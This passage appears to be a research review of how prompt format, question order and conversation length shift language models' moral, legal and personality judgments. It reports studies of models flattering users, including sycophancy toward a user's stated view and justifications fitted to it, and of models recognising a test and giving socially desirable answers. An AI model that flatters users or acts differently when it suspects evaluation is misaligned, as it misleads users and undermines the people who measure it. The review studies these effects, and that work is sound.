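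Hosseini and colleagues conclude that their findings still hold, noting that with 80 to 240 ratings per cell, even small differences become significant. That is a fair point about the 72%, and the tests also wrongly treat ratings from the same conversation as independent. The average differences are harder to explain by chance. If ratings had a standard deviation of one point, chance alone would make the averages of two groups of 80 independent ratings differ by about 0.13 points on average. Even if the eight ratings in a conversation were completely dependent, chance would produce a difference of only about 0.27, well below 0.44.

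The shifts also change how the models compare with people. The table shows average ratings of Patient B's responsibility on the five-point scale. The last column is the average from the shared conversations plus the reported shift.

| Responsible for | People | Models, shared conversation | Models, each question alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour | 4.42 | 4.43 | 4.04 |
| The disease | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.55 |
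| Missing the transplant | 3.56 | 3.37 | 3.52 |

Where models differ from people depends on whether the questions are asked in one conversation or in separate ones. When the questions share a conversation, models match people on the behaviour and fall below them on the other two questions. Hosseini and colleagues present this as a finding about how models differ from people. When each question is asked alone, models fall well below people on the behaviour and almost match them on the missed transplant.

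The central finding is more robust. Models choose at random far more often than people do in both formats. Most people (68%) gave the kidney to Patient A, and only about 29% chose at random. But the gap between models and people shrinks from about 54 percentage points to 35 when the questions are asked in separate conversations. That 19-point drop is hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that the shared conversation "does not create or inflate any of the key patterns". They treat the effect of turning on reasoning as worth reporting, and it changed the rate of random allocation by only 6.5 points.

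The best defence of using a shared conversation is that the human participants also judged a series of scenarios, which makes it the fair way to compare models with people. But a hospital can't infer from the results how a model would judge a single pair of patients.

The experiment can't show why the model chooses random allocation more often in the shared conversation, because that conversation differs from the separate prompts in two ways. The model has already judged similar scenarios and may repeat its earlier choice. It also receives the allocation question in the same message as a statement that deciding based on Patient B's behaviour would be unfair, which could make it more likely to choose a lottery. A further condition could separate these influences by giving each scenario a new session but keeping its questions together. The accompanying questions would be the more likely cause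 if random allocation stayed near 83%, and the earlier scenarios would be if it fell to 64%.

### Personality tests with the history kept

Researchers have compared formats more often on personality tests than on moral ones. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 120 statements such as "You worry about things", each with five possible answers from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". They presented each statement either alone or with all the earlier statements and answers in the conversation. The models ranged from GPT-3.5-Turbo to Llama 3.1 405B and all date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

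Keeping the conversation history usually made the answers more consistent. In one test, the researchers ran the questionnaire three times with the answer options in different orders. GPT-4-Turbo gave the same answer all three times on 45% of items when it saw each item alone, and on 91% when it could read its earlier answers. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the figure rose from 12% to 59%, but for Llama 3.3 70B it hardly changed. When the researchers varied the instructions instead, keeping the history lowered GPT-4-Turbo's consistency from 53% to 33%.

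A model can become more consistent just by copying its earlier answers. To test how much the conversation history mattered, Sandhan and colleagues replaced every earlier answer with the neutral option, "neither accurate nor inaccurate", which models normally chose for only two or three of the 120 items. The two GPT models then chose it for about 30 to 35 items, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose it for every item.

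A false history of identical answers is an extreme test, because a long run of them looks like an instruction to continue the pattern. When the history contained the models' own answers, the GPT models' personality scores moved furthest from those they got with each item alone. Susceptibility to a false history is therefore a poor guide to how much a real one will change a model's scores.

Sandhan and colleagues also tested the effect of order alone, keeping the conversation history and presenting the same items in random order, grouped by personality trait, or rotating through the traits. The GPT models' scores stayed stable, but those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B shifted considerably, especially when the items were grouped by trait. These two models had given identical answers every time a run was repeated unchanged, so the shifts are unlikely to be due to chance. It is less certain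 that the GPT models' answers were stable, because each trait score averages many items and changes in opposite directions would cancel out.

Other studies disagree about whether keeping the conversation history makes answers more stable. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) collected more than two million responses from 25 open models. It found that reordering the questions alone could shift scores substantially, and that including the history could make them more variable. *LLMs and Personalities*, a shorter workshop study, reports the same two results.

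A difference in design may explain part of the conflict. Sandhan and colleagues kept the question order fixed across the three runs they compared for consistency, so each run built up a similar history. If the order changes between runs, each question follows different questions and answers, and a model whose answers depend on that history will give more varied answers.

### Ten scores in one reply

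Models that grade text often score several qualities at once. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, had four models rate the description of a new business from 0 to 100 on ten criteria, such as its team and its finances. The models did this 30 times with a separate prompt for each criterion and 30 times with all ten criteria in one prompt. The researchers then changed the order of the criteria in the joint prompt. The table shows how many of the ten criteria had significantly different scores after each change.

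| Model | All together instead of separately | Different order in the joint prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 10 |

The newer models were less sensitive to the order of the criteria, but scoring all the criteria together still changed most of their ratings. Most of the changes were modest, with the largest just under 10 points for GPT-5 and about 15 for GPT-4o. These results come from a single business description, so the counts may differ for other texts.

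Shuffling the questions about a moral dilemma would likewise not reveal the effect of asking them together.

### How many items give the test away?

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item personality test in batches of one to 20 questions per prompt, starting a new session for each batch. The models described themselves in more flattering terms as the batches grew.

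GPT-4 scored 2.87 out of 5 on neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and negative emotion, when each prompt contained one questionnaire item, and 2.02 when each contained 20. Its scores on the four traits people generally admire, such as conscientiousness, rose by 0.73 to 0.96 points. The average change was 1.2 times the standard deviation among people, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to roughly the top eighth. Going from one item to ten changed Llama 3's scores by 0.98 standard deviations, Claude 3 Opus's by 0.62 and the older Llama 2's by only 0.18.

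Salecha and colleagues think the models recognise that they are taking a personality test. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as coming from a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Even with only one question in the prompt, telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey changed its answers about as much as showing it five items at once.

The second result is the better evidence because the shift appears without any neighbouring items. It also means that separate sessions don't guarantee a neutral answer, since a prompt that begins "This is a moral psychology questionnaire" could have the same effect as a page of questions.

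Randomising the order of the questions made little difference, so the shift is a context effect with no sign of an order effect. A habit of agreeing with statements doesn't fully explain the shift, which fell by only about half when the researchers reversed every item so that agreement indicated the opposite trait.

These models are now old, but *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) found the same tendency to give flattering answers in nine models on ordinary rating scales. The tendency was much weaker when the models had to choose between equally desirable statements.

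Salecha and colleagues suspect that their result for the Big Five personality traits extends to other equally popular tests. Nobody seems to have varied the batch size of a moral questionnaire in the same way. The effect could be at least as strong there, since moral items usually have an answer that sounds better. It might have contributed to the kidney results, if several similar scenarios in a row make it obvious that the conversation is an ethics test and a lottery seems the safest answer.

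### Does one conversation produce one coherent respondent?

A person's answers to a questionnaire tend to fit together. Someone who values independence and new experiences, for example, will probably care less about conformity. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) examined whether a model's answers in one session also fit together in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* They gave six models all 57 items of a standard values questionnaire in a single prompt, 300 times for each version of the instructions. Each item describes a person, such as someone who finds it important to take care of those close to them, and the model rates how similar it is to that person.

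The researchers mapped the 19 values, placing those that tend to rise and fall together close to each other, and compared each model's map with the human one. With plain instructions, the difference ranged from 0.42 to 0.92, where 0 is a perfect match. The models either gave almost the same answers every time or contradicted themselves on items about the same value.

The match became much closer when the prompt assigned just one of the 19 values, as in "Answer as a person that is obeying all rules and laws". The difference then fell to between 0.10 and 0.23. To answer as a coherent respondent, the model therefore needed some description of whom to imitate, as well as all the items in one conversation.

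Rozen and colleagues tested two Llama models with all the items in a single prompt and with the items asked in turn. Neither format consistently produced answers closer to the human pattern. When the larger model played a character it had invented, the difference from the human pattern was 0.20 with items in turn and about 0.4 with all items together, but the smaller model did slightly better with all items together. Rozen and colleagues did not test separate sessions.

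Answers may also depend on when in a conversation the questionnaire is given. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models playing a character answered the same questionnaire at turn 6 and turn 18, and their average scores changed by no more than 0.2 points. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), five models played patients and completed a clinical questionnaire before and after a neutral nine-exchange conversation. Scores rose in four of them.

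### Choosing a format

To compare a model with people, a researcher should copy what each participant saw, including the number of cases, the questions on each page and any variation in order. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) set out to match their human surveys as closely as possible, but each person rated eight short descriptions of people, such as job applicants, while the models rated each description 200 times independently. By the eighth description, a person has seen what varies between them and may have guessed the purpose of the study, whereas a model that sees only one description has less information from which to work out either.

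Using the same format doesn't guarantee that it affects models the way it affects people. Social scientists use such descriptions partly because they hide what a study is about, which makes people less likely to give the answer that sounds best. Weeber and colleagues did not find this benefit in models trained to follow instructions, which tended to favour marginalised groups when the description named them.

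Measuring how a model judges each case in isolation requires a separate session for each case and a prompt that doesn't name the test. Questions about the same case should also have separate sessions, unless one is meant to inform another. Camuffo and colleagues give similar advice for scoring text.

Sandhan and colleagues object that isolated questions are artificial because real users talk to models in conversations. They are right that a model's answer in a new session may not predict its answer later in a chat. But a questionnaire given in one conversation is also unusual, since someone who asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague has rarely just asked it 119 questions about its personality. Predicting how a model will answer in ordinary use requires testing it with conversation histories similar to those of real users.

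Reducing computation is a poor reason to put a whole questionnaire in one prompt. With 57 items, the model processes each item once in either one prompt or separate sessions, though separate sessions also repeat the instructions each time. If the items are asked one at a time in a single conversation, the model processes 1 + 2 + … + 57 = 1,653 items, because each request includes all the earlier ones.

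## Does the order in which reasons and evidence arrive change the verdict?

People can also describe a single dilemma in different orders. Someone wondering whether to report a colleague may start with the harm to customers and then mention the colleague's sick child, or the other way round. Current models sometimes give opposite advice depending on the order, and they tend to give more weight to the later reason when the two arrive in separate messages.

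### One reason for and one against

Tennant and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, took 200 dilemmas from MoReBench, a collection of cases where two values conflict and reasonable people could disagree. Half are everyday problems, such as whether to buy cheap supplies for a charity event from a shop that sells sweatshop goods. The other half are higher-risk choices that an AI agent might face.

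A scripted user describes the dilemma, gives one reason for acting and one against, and finally asks, "So what do I do?" The researchers varied four things:

- which reason came first
- whether the reasons came in one message or two
- whether the user favoured the action, opposed it or gave no opinion
- whether the user later added a relevant fact, an irrelevant remark or nothing, with the fact and the remark each also tried in capital letters

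This makes 60 conversations for each dilemma and model, or 48,000 across the four models. The models could answer at length, so Gemini 3.1 Pro scored their advice from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it), in steps of 0.25. Two people checked a sample of 50 questions per model. They agreed exactly with Gemini's score 86% of the time and with each other 94% of the time.

Changing the order of the reasons reversed the recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Giving the reasons in two messages instead of one reversed it in 10% to 24%.

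The average scores show which reason gained. The table gives odds ratios calculated from the study's statistical estimates, where 1 means no effect. At 1.66, the change would raise a model's 50% chance of scoring above some point on the scale to 62%.

| Model | Reason for acting comes last, one message | Reason for acting comes last, two messages | User favours the action instead of opposing it |
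|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.02 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.04 | 1.48 | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1.04 | 1.64 | 1.61 |

All four models showed recency when the reasons came in two messages. None showed a statistically significant order effect on average when all the reasons came in one message. A direct test confirmed that the effect of order depended on the number of messages.

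Claude and Gemini 2.5 became clearly more negative when the reason against acting came in a later message, but not clearly more positive when the reason for acting did. The other two models shifted toward whichever reason came later.

### How much of this is chance?

Tennant and colleagues did not measure how often verdicts flip by chance, so the flip rates of 13% to 22% have no baseline. They set the temperature to 0 and fixed the random seed, but cost kept them from trying more seeds, and some verdicts would surely have flipped if they had run the same conversation twice. A flip can also be a small change in advice. Advice to stall and then not act scores −0.25, and advice to do part of the action scores 0.25, so changing from one to the other counts as a flip.

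The average shift is better evidence of an order effect than the flip rate, because chance should produce as many flips towards the first reason as towards the second. Each average used to calculate the odds ratios covers 3,000 conversations. The statistical model gives each dilemma its own baseline but assumes that order affects every dilemma equally, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. The later reason gained in all four language models and both sets of dilemmas, which is more reassuring.

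Irrelevant remarks, such as a comment on the lovely weather, changed the average score by no more than 0.027 points in any model. They may still have changed individual verdicts, since opposite flips cancel out in an average. Counting how often the weather remark reversed a recommendation would have provided the missing baseline for how often verdicts flip without a relevant reason.

The models did respond to relevant facts. A new practical constraint, such as a deadline, changed the average score by up to 0.66 points on everyday dilemmas. Claude's scores changed less than the other models', and on the AI dilemmas they changed by only 0.15 points when the new fact favoured acting. In one conversation Claude told the user that each round had "escalated constraints to justify inaction", and Tennant and colleagues wonder whether it suspected a test.

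### When the user states a view

In two-thirds of the conversations, the script replaced the model's first reply with a question asking what the user thought they should do. The user's answer moved both Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro towards the view the user stated by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale's two-point range. Shifts on single dilemmas reached 1.5 points.

In their analysis of irrelevant remarks, Tennant and colleagues treated average differences below 0.20 points as negligible, and the average effect of the user's view falls below that threshold. But the odds ratios in the table, which compare a user who favours the action with one who opposes it, are 1.61 to 1.85 in the three models. A stated opinion therefore mattered about as much as the order of two separate messages.

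The user's view had no significant effect on Claude's verdicts. Claude seemed to push back against users who opposed acting in the AI dilemmas, but this could be chance.

Claude gave more weight to the later reason but hardly responded to an outright opinion, so its recency effect is hard to explain as a response to hints about the answer the user wants. Still, a model might disregard a bare opinion and follow one that comes with a reason.

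Tennant and colleagues argue that models fit their justifications as well as their verdicts to the user's view, which they call moral deliberative sycophancy. They had a judge model flag passages that seemed to rationalise what the user wanted. One flagged reply advised an artist to think of a conventional job as a "patron" rather than as giving up. The judge flagged more passages when the user had stated a view, especially in the reply right after. But it also flagged passages when the user had stated no view, so some of what it detected was a general habit of reassurance.

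### Guilt ratings with and without an early verdict

Evidence about a crime is a stricter test of order effects than reasons in a dilemma, because probability theory gives a standard for combining evidence. In the simplest case, each piece multiplies the odds of guilt by a number that expresses its strength. If the odds start even, and one piece multiplies them by 4 and another by ½, the result is 2 to 1, or a 67% probability of guilt, whichever piece comes first.

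People do not meet this standard. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, gave summaries of six real Polish criminal cases to 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 defence attorneys and 40 people without legal training. Each summary stated the charges, followed by an incriminating part and an exonerating part in either order. Participants rated guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). For half the cases, they also rated guilt after the first part.

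Guilt ratings were higher when the incriminating part came last. The lawyers and judges were not reliably better than the others, but the groups were so small that the study could have missed a difference.

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, by Toscane Bessis and colleagues, repeats the experiment with English translations and two OpenAI models. Each model judged one case per session, in 720 sessions, and answered only with numbers. The table compares average final ratings.

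| Judge | Early rating? | Exonerating part last | Incriminating part last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| People | No | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Yes | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

GPT-4o's order effect was at least as large as people's, and GPT-5.2's was much smaller. The smallest differences for GPT-5.2 need some caution because the software assigned cases at random. Some cells therefore contain more of the cases that look worst for the defendant, which alone could shift a gap by two or three tenths. GPT-5.2's order effect is still credible because it appeared under all four sets of instructions that Bessis and colleagues tried.

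They also repeated the experiment at a lower temperature, and the average ratings correlated almost perfectly with the original ones. This is limited evidence that the order effect stayed the same, because the six cases differ so much in apparent guilt that the correlation would be high even if the effect had changed.

### The evaluation bias

In all three groups, the gap between the two orders was larger when people gave an early rating. Wojciechowski and colleagues call this the Evaluation Bias, meaning that people judge the second of two opposed pieces of information more extremely if they have rated the first rather than only read it. After an early rating, people's final ratings fell by 0.54 when the exonerating part came last and rose by 0.39 when the incriminating part came last.

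GPT-4o's final ratings rose in both orders, by 0.70 and 1.27. Bessis and colleagues treat this as a different effect and call it a measurement bias. But the change can be divided into two parts. Let *e* be the change caused by an early rating when the exonerating part comes last, and *i* the change when the incriminating part comes last:

- general shift = ½(*i* + *e*)
- evaluation bias = ½(*i* − *e*)

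| Judge | General shift | Evaluation bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.99 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.15 | 0.19 |
| People | −0.08 | 0.47 |

On these figures, GPT-4o has some of the human bias and also generally finds the defendant guiltier after an early rating. A statistical test found no reliable difference between people and the two models in how much an early rating widened the gap, though the test would probably miss a modest difference.

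Bessis and colleagues suggest that a model may anchor on its own first rating. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, found that an earlier score in the input shifted later scores in seven of the eight models they tested. On a classification task, an earlier wrong label changed about 10% of correct judgments to that label.

Anchoring explains GPT-4o's result for only one of the two orders. When a model reads the incriminating part first, its first rating will usually be high, which could keep its final rating high. When it reads the exonerating part first, its first rating should usually be low and should hold the final one down, but GPT-4o's final rating rose by 1.27. Anchoring should narrow the gap between the two orders, but the gap widened in every group.

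Wojciechowski and colleagues explain the human bias with the same quantum mathematics that produced the QQ equality. The two lines now stand for "guilty" and "innocent", and evidence turns the arrow that represents a person's opinion. Suppose that after the incriminating part the arrow lies 20° from the "guilty" line, on the side away from "innocent", and the exonerating part turns it 60° towards "innocent":

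1. Without an early verdict, the arrow ends 40° from "guilty", and the probability of judging the defendant innocent is sin² 40°, or 41%.
2. After an early verdict of "guilty", the arrow starts on that line and ends 60° away, and the probability is sin² 60°, or 75%.

The early verdict has made the later one more extreme. In this simple version, however, the prediction reverses if the arrow starts on the other side of the "guilty" line, so the explanation depends on where opinions are assumed to start. It also does not obviously explain GPT-4o's general shift towards guilt.

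Bessis and colleagues propose asking a neutral question between the two parts of the evidence to test whether it matters that the early question is about guilt. If the final ratings still change, the extra exchange is probably responsible.

### Why would separate messages matter?

When the reasons come in two messages, the model replies to the first before it sees the second. In the resort conversation published by Tennant and colleagues, the guest deciding whether to expose the management first mentions only that he could carry on enjoying his holiday if he stayed silent. Claude calls this a weak reason. The guest then reveals that the management exploits local people and destroys the environment, and Claude writes a second long reply about how serious that is. Both replies are already in the conversation when he asks what to do.

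An early reply could instead make the first reason count for more, if models mainly tried to stay consistent with their first advice. But all four models gave more weight to the later message, which suggests that any such tendency is weaker than whatever favours that message.

One candidate comes from psychology. In the belief-adjustment model that Hogarth and Einhorn published in 1992, people who judge step by step hold a running belief and adjust it after each item. In a simple version, a belief in guilt *S* and an item of strength *s*, both between 0 and 1, combine like this:

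- incriminating item: new belief = *S* + *s*(1 − *S*)
- exonerating item: new belief = *S* − *sS*

Suppose a judge starts with a belief in guilt of 0.5 and adjusts it after each of two opposed items of evidence, both of strength 0.4. If the incriminating item comes first, the belief rises to 0.7 and then falls to 0.42. If it comes second, the belief falls to 0.3 and then rises to 0.58. The second item has more effect than it would have had if it came first, because the first item leaves more belief, or more doubt, for it to remove. A judge who weighs both items together before adjusting stays at 0.5 in either order, because the items cancel out.

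This would explain why order matters across messages but not within one, if each of a model's replies works like an adjustment to the one before. Evidence from people gives this explanation some support. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado (2025) gave 159 people four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence about a possible murder. Those who judged after every piece put the probability of guilt at 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when it came first. Those who read each side's evidence as a whole showed no order effect.

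The second group had also given a judgment after the first side's evidence, so a single early judgment was not enough to produce recency. In a follow-up, 93 participants judged the first side piece by piece and the second side as a whole. The averages were 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with it first, a difference that could be chance. For these people, recency seems to have depended on taking the later evidence in small steps. That fits poorly with the results of Wojciechowski and colleagues, whose participants showed a larger order effect when they gave an early rating, even though they gave only one.

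A reason that arrives late may also seem like new information. Someone who adds a con after hearing the advice appears to be saying that the advice missed something, while listing the pro and con in one message suggests that the person has already weighed both. A model trained on human conversation could reasonably give the late reason extra weight, even though the researchers chose the order.

To separate these explanations, a researcher could keep the two messages but replace the model's first reply with "I see, go on." If the recency effect disappears, the model's original reply to the first reason probably caused it. If the effect remains, the model gives the later message extra weight regardless of that reply.

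Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) came close to this comparison in *BayesBench*. They gave seven open-weight models 100 posts from *Am I the Asshole?* one piece at a time and measured the probability each model assigned to the poster being at fault. In one version, only neutral acknowledgements came between the pieces. In the other, a simulated poster told the story and the model replied as an adviser after each piece.

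The models that gave advice were more lenient towards the poster. The difference was largest early on, when the posts mostly gave background. It shrank in larger models as the evidence came in, but smaller models tended to stay biased. One small Llama model told an apologetic poster that they had done nothing wrong, although the evidence suggested otherwise, and that reassurance remained in the conversation.

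So a model's own replies may well affect how it judges later evidence. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replying, because the simulated poster also rewrote the evidence in their own voice. Samanta and colleagues kept the pieces of each story in a fixed order, so their results show a context effect but can't show whether replying causes a recency effect.

### Can instructions or reasoning remove the effect?

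Bessis and colleagues tried three new sets of instructions. In one, they told the model to act as an impartial legal expert. In another, they told it to take its time and reason carefully, and in the third, they also told it to be ready to justify its rating from the details of the case. For GPT-4o, the instruction to be careful reduced the order effect by 0.32 points, and the other two made no reliable difference. For GPT-5.2, the instruction to be ready to justify the rating increased the order effect by 0.39 points. None of the three sets eliminated the order effect in either model.

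An instruction that reduces the effect of order may do so for reasons unrelated to its content. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) tests ways of organising evidence in the prompt and includes a sham change as a control. In two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, the sham alone cut the effect of order from 41.8 to 16.0 percentage points in one and from 26.7 to 11.7 in the other. Without that control, a researcher could have credited the whole improvement to better organisation.

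Models that reason before they answer may be less sensitive to order. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on factual questions, the order of correct and conflicting evidence generally mattered less for reasoning models, and least for o3-mini. But the four models that Tennant and colleagues tested still favoured the later message when run with their default reasoning settings.

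A user can instead start a new session and put all the reasons in one message. For the four models in that study, this should remove most of the average tilt towards the last reason. It may not work for every model, since GPT-4o's guilt ratings differed by 1.23 points between the two orders even when the model gave no early rating.

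## Do a model's moral positions drift over a long conversation?

Models often change their stated position when a user or another model keeps arguing with them. There is much less evidence that moral verdicts drift when nobody is arguing and the conversation simply gets longer.

A model may change its position because the user made a good argument, which would not be a fault. To test for this, a researcher can have one user argue for a claim and another argue against it in separate conversations. If the model ends up agreeing with both, it is probably following the user rather than the better argument.

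### Five turns with a persistent user

Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, ran this test on 13 models. In each five-turn conversation, held in Brazilian Portuguese, Claude Opus 4.6 played a user discussing one of 38 claims, such as that Brazil should decriminalise abortion. The user supported the claim, opposed it or was undecided. In half the conversations the user kept asking for the model's opinion, and in the other half the user debated the claim without asking for it. Another model classified the tested model's final reply as agreement, disagreement, neutrality or refusal.

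The median model sided with both opposing users on 50% of the claims when they asked for its opinion, and on 79% when they debated it. The debate figure was 95% for Llama 4 Maverick but 8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The claims ranged from economic policy to the shape of the Earth. Even when asked directly, nearly all the large models mirrored the user on some of them, including those about euthanasia and veganism. The debate figures may be too high because nobody asks for the model's opinion in those conversations, so the judge has to infer it from how much the model concedes.

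The researchers also had the judge classify every reply in 289 of the conversations. The model kept the same verdict through all five turns in 31.5% of them. In another 49.1%, it began by staying neutral or refusing and ended by taking a side. The remaining 19.4% includes every other kind of change, so at most 19.4% of the conversations were outright reversals.

Errors by the judge explain only a small part of the instability. With a slightly different prompt, the judge gave the same verdict on 92% of final replies, which would fit a random error rate of about 4% per verdict. At that rate, a model that never changed its position would appear steady over five turns in about 82% of conversations (0.96⁵).

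When the user took a side and asked for the model's opinion, the share of replies that matched the user's side rose from 22% at the first turn to 71% at the fifth. In debate, it rose from 41% to 78%. Tennant and colleagues found much smaller effects when a user stated a view only once. When an undecided user kept asking for an opinion, models had taken a side in 96% of conversations by the fourth turn.

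Nogueira and colleagues then tried to change positions that models already held. They took 200 combinations of model and claim in which the model had taken a side in debate with an undecided user, and had a new user argue the opposite. Playing the new user, Opus 4.6 persuaded the model in 71% of these conversations, and two weaker models did so in about 59%. Three of the tested models (Kimi K2, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) were persuaded in only 6% to 27%.

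Many of the positions that changed were probably weak to begin with. In debates with an undecided user, models took a side in only 8% of first replies and often didn't take one until the fifth turn. Some positions would have changed anyway, since rerunning an identical conversation changed the final verdict in 21% of 148 cases.

### Ten rounds of argument between models

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for a verdict, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. For the discussions, they used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries on which the paired models disagreed. In one dilemma, a city must decide whether street artists can perform with loudspeakers while their permit is delayed.

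In the debates, each model argued for its own side. In the persuasion runs, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's mind with a particular technique, such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy. The table shows how often answers changed.

| Model | Stated view, after debate | Chosen action, after debate | Stated view, after factual persuasion | Chosen action, after factual persuasion |
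|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 24.4% | 19.4% |

Geng and colleagues call the chosen action "behaviour". In the artists' case, the model answers in its own words as a city official, and another model decides which side the answer supports. This is closer to asking the question in a second way than to observing what the model does.

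The figures are hard to interpret as moral drift. Geng and colleagues don't report how often verdicts change by chance. Dilemmas that divide two models are probably close calls, on which verdicts vary most between runs. The percentages also combine the dilemmas with the safety queries, in which one model was willing to answer a risky request and the other refused. Claude often refused, and Geng and colleagues say this made it more likely to persuade its partner that a request was harmful. So some of GPT-5's large shift may be growing caution about risky requests rather than a change of moral view.

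For GPT-5 and Claude, most of the change in stated views came in the early rounds, but their answers about what they would do kept changing as the conversation went on. A researcher who stopped after two rounds would see most of the change in views but underestimate the change in chosen actions.

How far a model moves also depends on the distance between its view and the one argued for. Wang and Koch gave models a single argument for a different rating on their seven-point scale. The average rating moved 30% to 50% of the way to the argued rating when that rating was one or two points away, but only 7% to 24% of the way when it was four or more points away. A user might therefore move a model further in small steps than by arguing for the opposite verdict at once, though Wang and Koch did not test a series of steps. Wiegmann and colleagues' intermediate trolley cases seemed to strengthen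 the order effect in people in a similar way.

### Answering at once or in turn

When several models judge a case together, the result depends on whether they can see each other's verdicts before giving their own. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models assign blame in 1,000 posts from *Am I the Asshole?*, chosen because commenters disagreed about them. In one format, both models answered at the same time, then read each other's verdicts and reasons and answered again, for up to four rounds. Debates stopped once the models agreed, so models could revise their verdicts only if they initially disagreed. The last column below is calculated from the published rates.

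| Model | Opponent | Revised, all dilemmas | Revised, dilemmas with initial disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.6% | 1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 83% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.1% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 | 41.2% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.3% | 71% |

GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only about 1% of its disagreements with Gemini, whereas two independent runs of GPT-4.1 disagreed on about 2.6% of the similar posts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected. GPT-4.1 seems to have kept its first verdict because that verdict was still in the conversation, just as other models stuck to answers planted in theirs.

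GPT-4.1 behaved quite differently when the models took turns. When Claude answered first and GPT-4.1 could read its verdict, the two agreed in the first round on nearly 90% of dilemmas, compared with 66% when they answered at the same time. When GPT-4.1 answered first, they agreed on only 40%.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate how much each language model follows other speakers from how much it repeats its own verdicts. Each earlier speaker in the same round who had chosen a verdict multiplied the odds that GPT-4.1 would choose it too by 9.2, which would raise a probability of 20% to 70%. The odds rose 5.2-fold for Gemini and hardly at all for Claude. Having given a verdict in the previous round multiplied the odds of repeating it by 8.3 for GPT-4.1, 4.4 for Claude and 2.8 for Gemini. GPT-4.1 therefore tends to follow whoever speaks before it, but sticks to its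 own verdict once it has given one.

The 40% figure is puzzling because the two models agreed 66% of the time when neither could see the other's verdict. Claude may have moved away from GPT-4.1's verdicts, which would be a contrast effect, but the statistical model shows no such tendency for Claude overall. It does show one for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose odds of choosing a verdict halved when an earlier speaker had chosen it. The researchers ran each experiment only once, and the three main models date from early 2025 or before and do not reason before answering.

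The number of opponents also matters. Wang and Koch had each of seven models rate a dilemma, read arguments from three copies of itself, and rate the dilemma again. When two of the three copies argued against the model's rating, five of the seven models became more confident in their original rating. When all three did, GPT-5.4, GPT-4o and Qwen-3.7-Max lost confidence, but GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 still did not. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that models made more utilitarian judgments when they discussed dilemmas in groups than when they judged them alone.

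### When nobody is arguing

Geng and colleagues also had six models read and summarise long political texts, then answer 51 questions on subjects such as gun control and the death penalty. Nobody tried to persuade the models, although a partisan text is itself a kind of argument. Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27.2% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4 on 18.4%, and the other four models on 7% to 14%. The changes tended towards the politics of the text.

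Shifts were smaller when the models researched the same books on the web themselves, which left shorter excerpts in the conversation. GPT-5 then changed its position on only 1.7% of questions. Random variation would therefore change at most roughly 1.7% of its positions on those questions, so its 13.5% shift after reading is unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers then hid the sentences most relevant to each question. On a small set of conservative texts and ten questions, Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers when 200 sentences were hidden. A text's general outlook can apparently change a model's answers even without the passages that address the question. This may matter for moral verdicts too, but the study did not test models on dilemmas after they read the texts.

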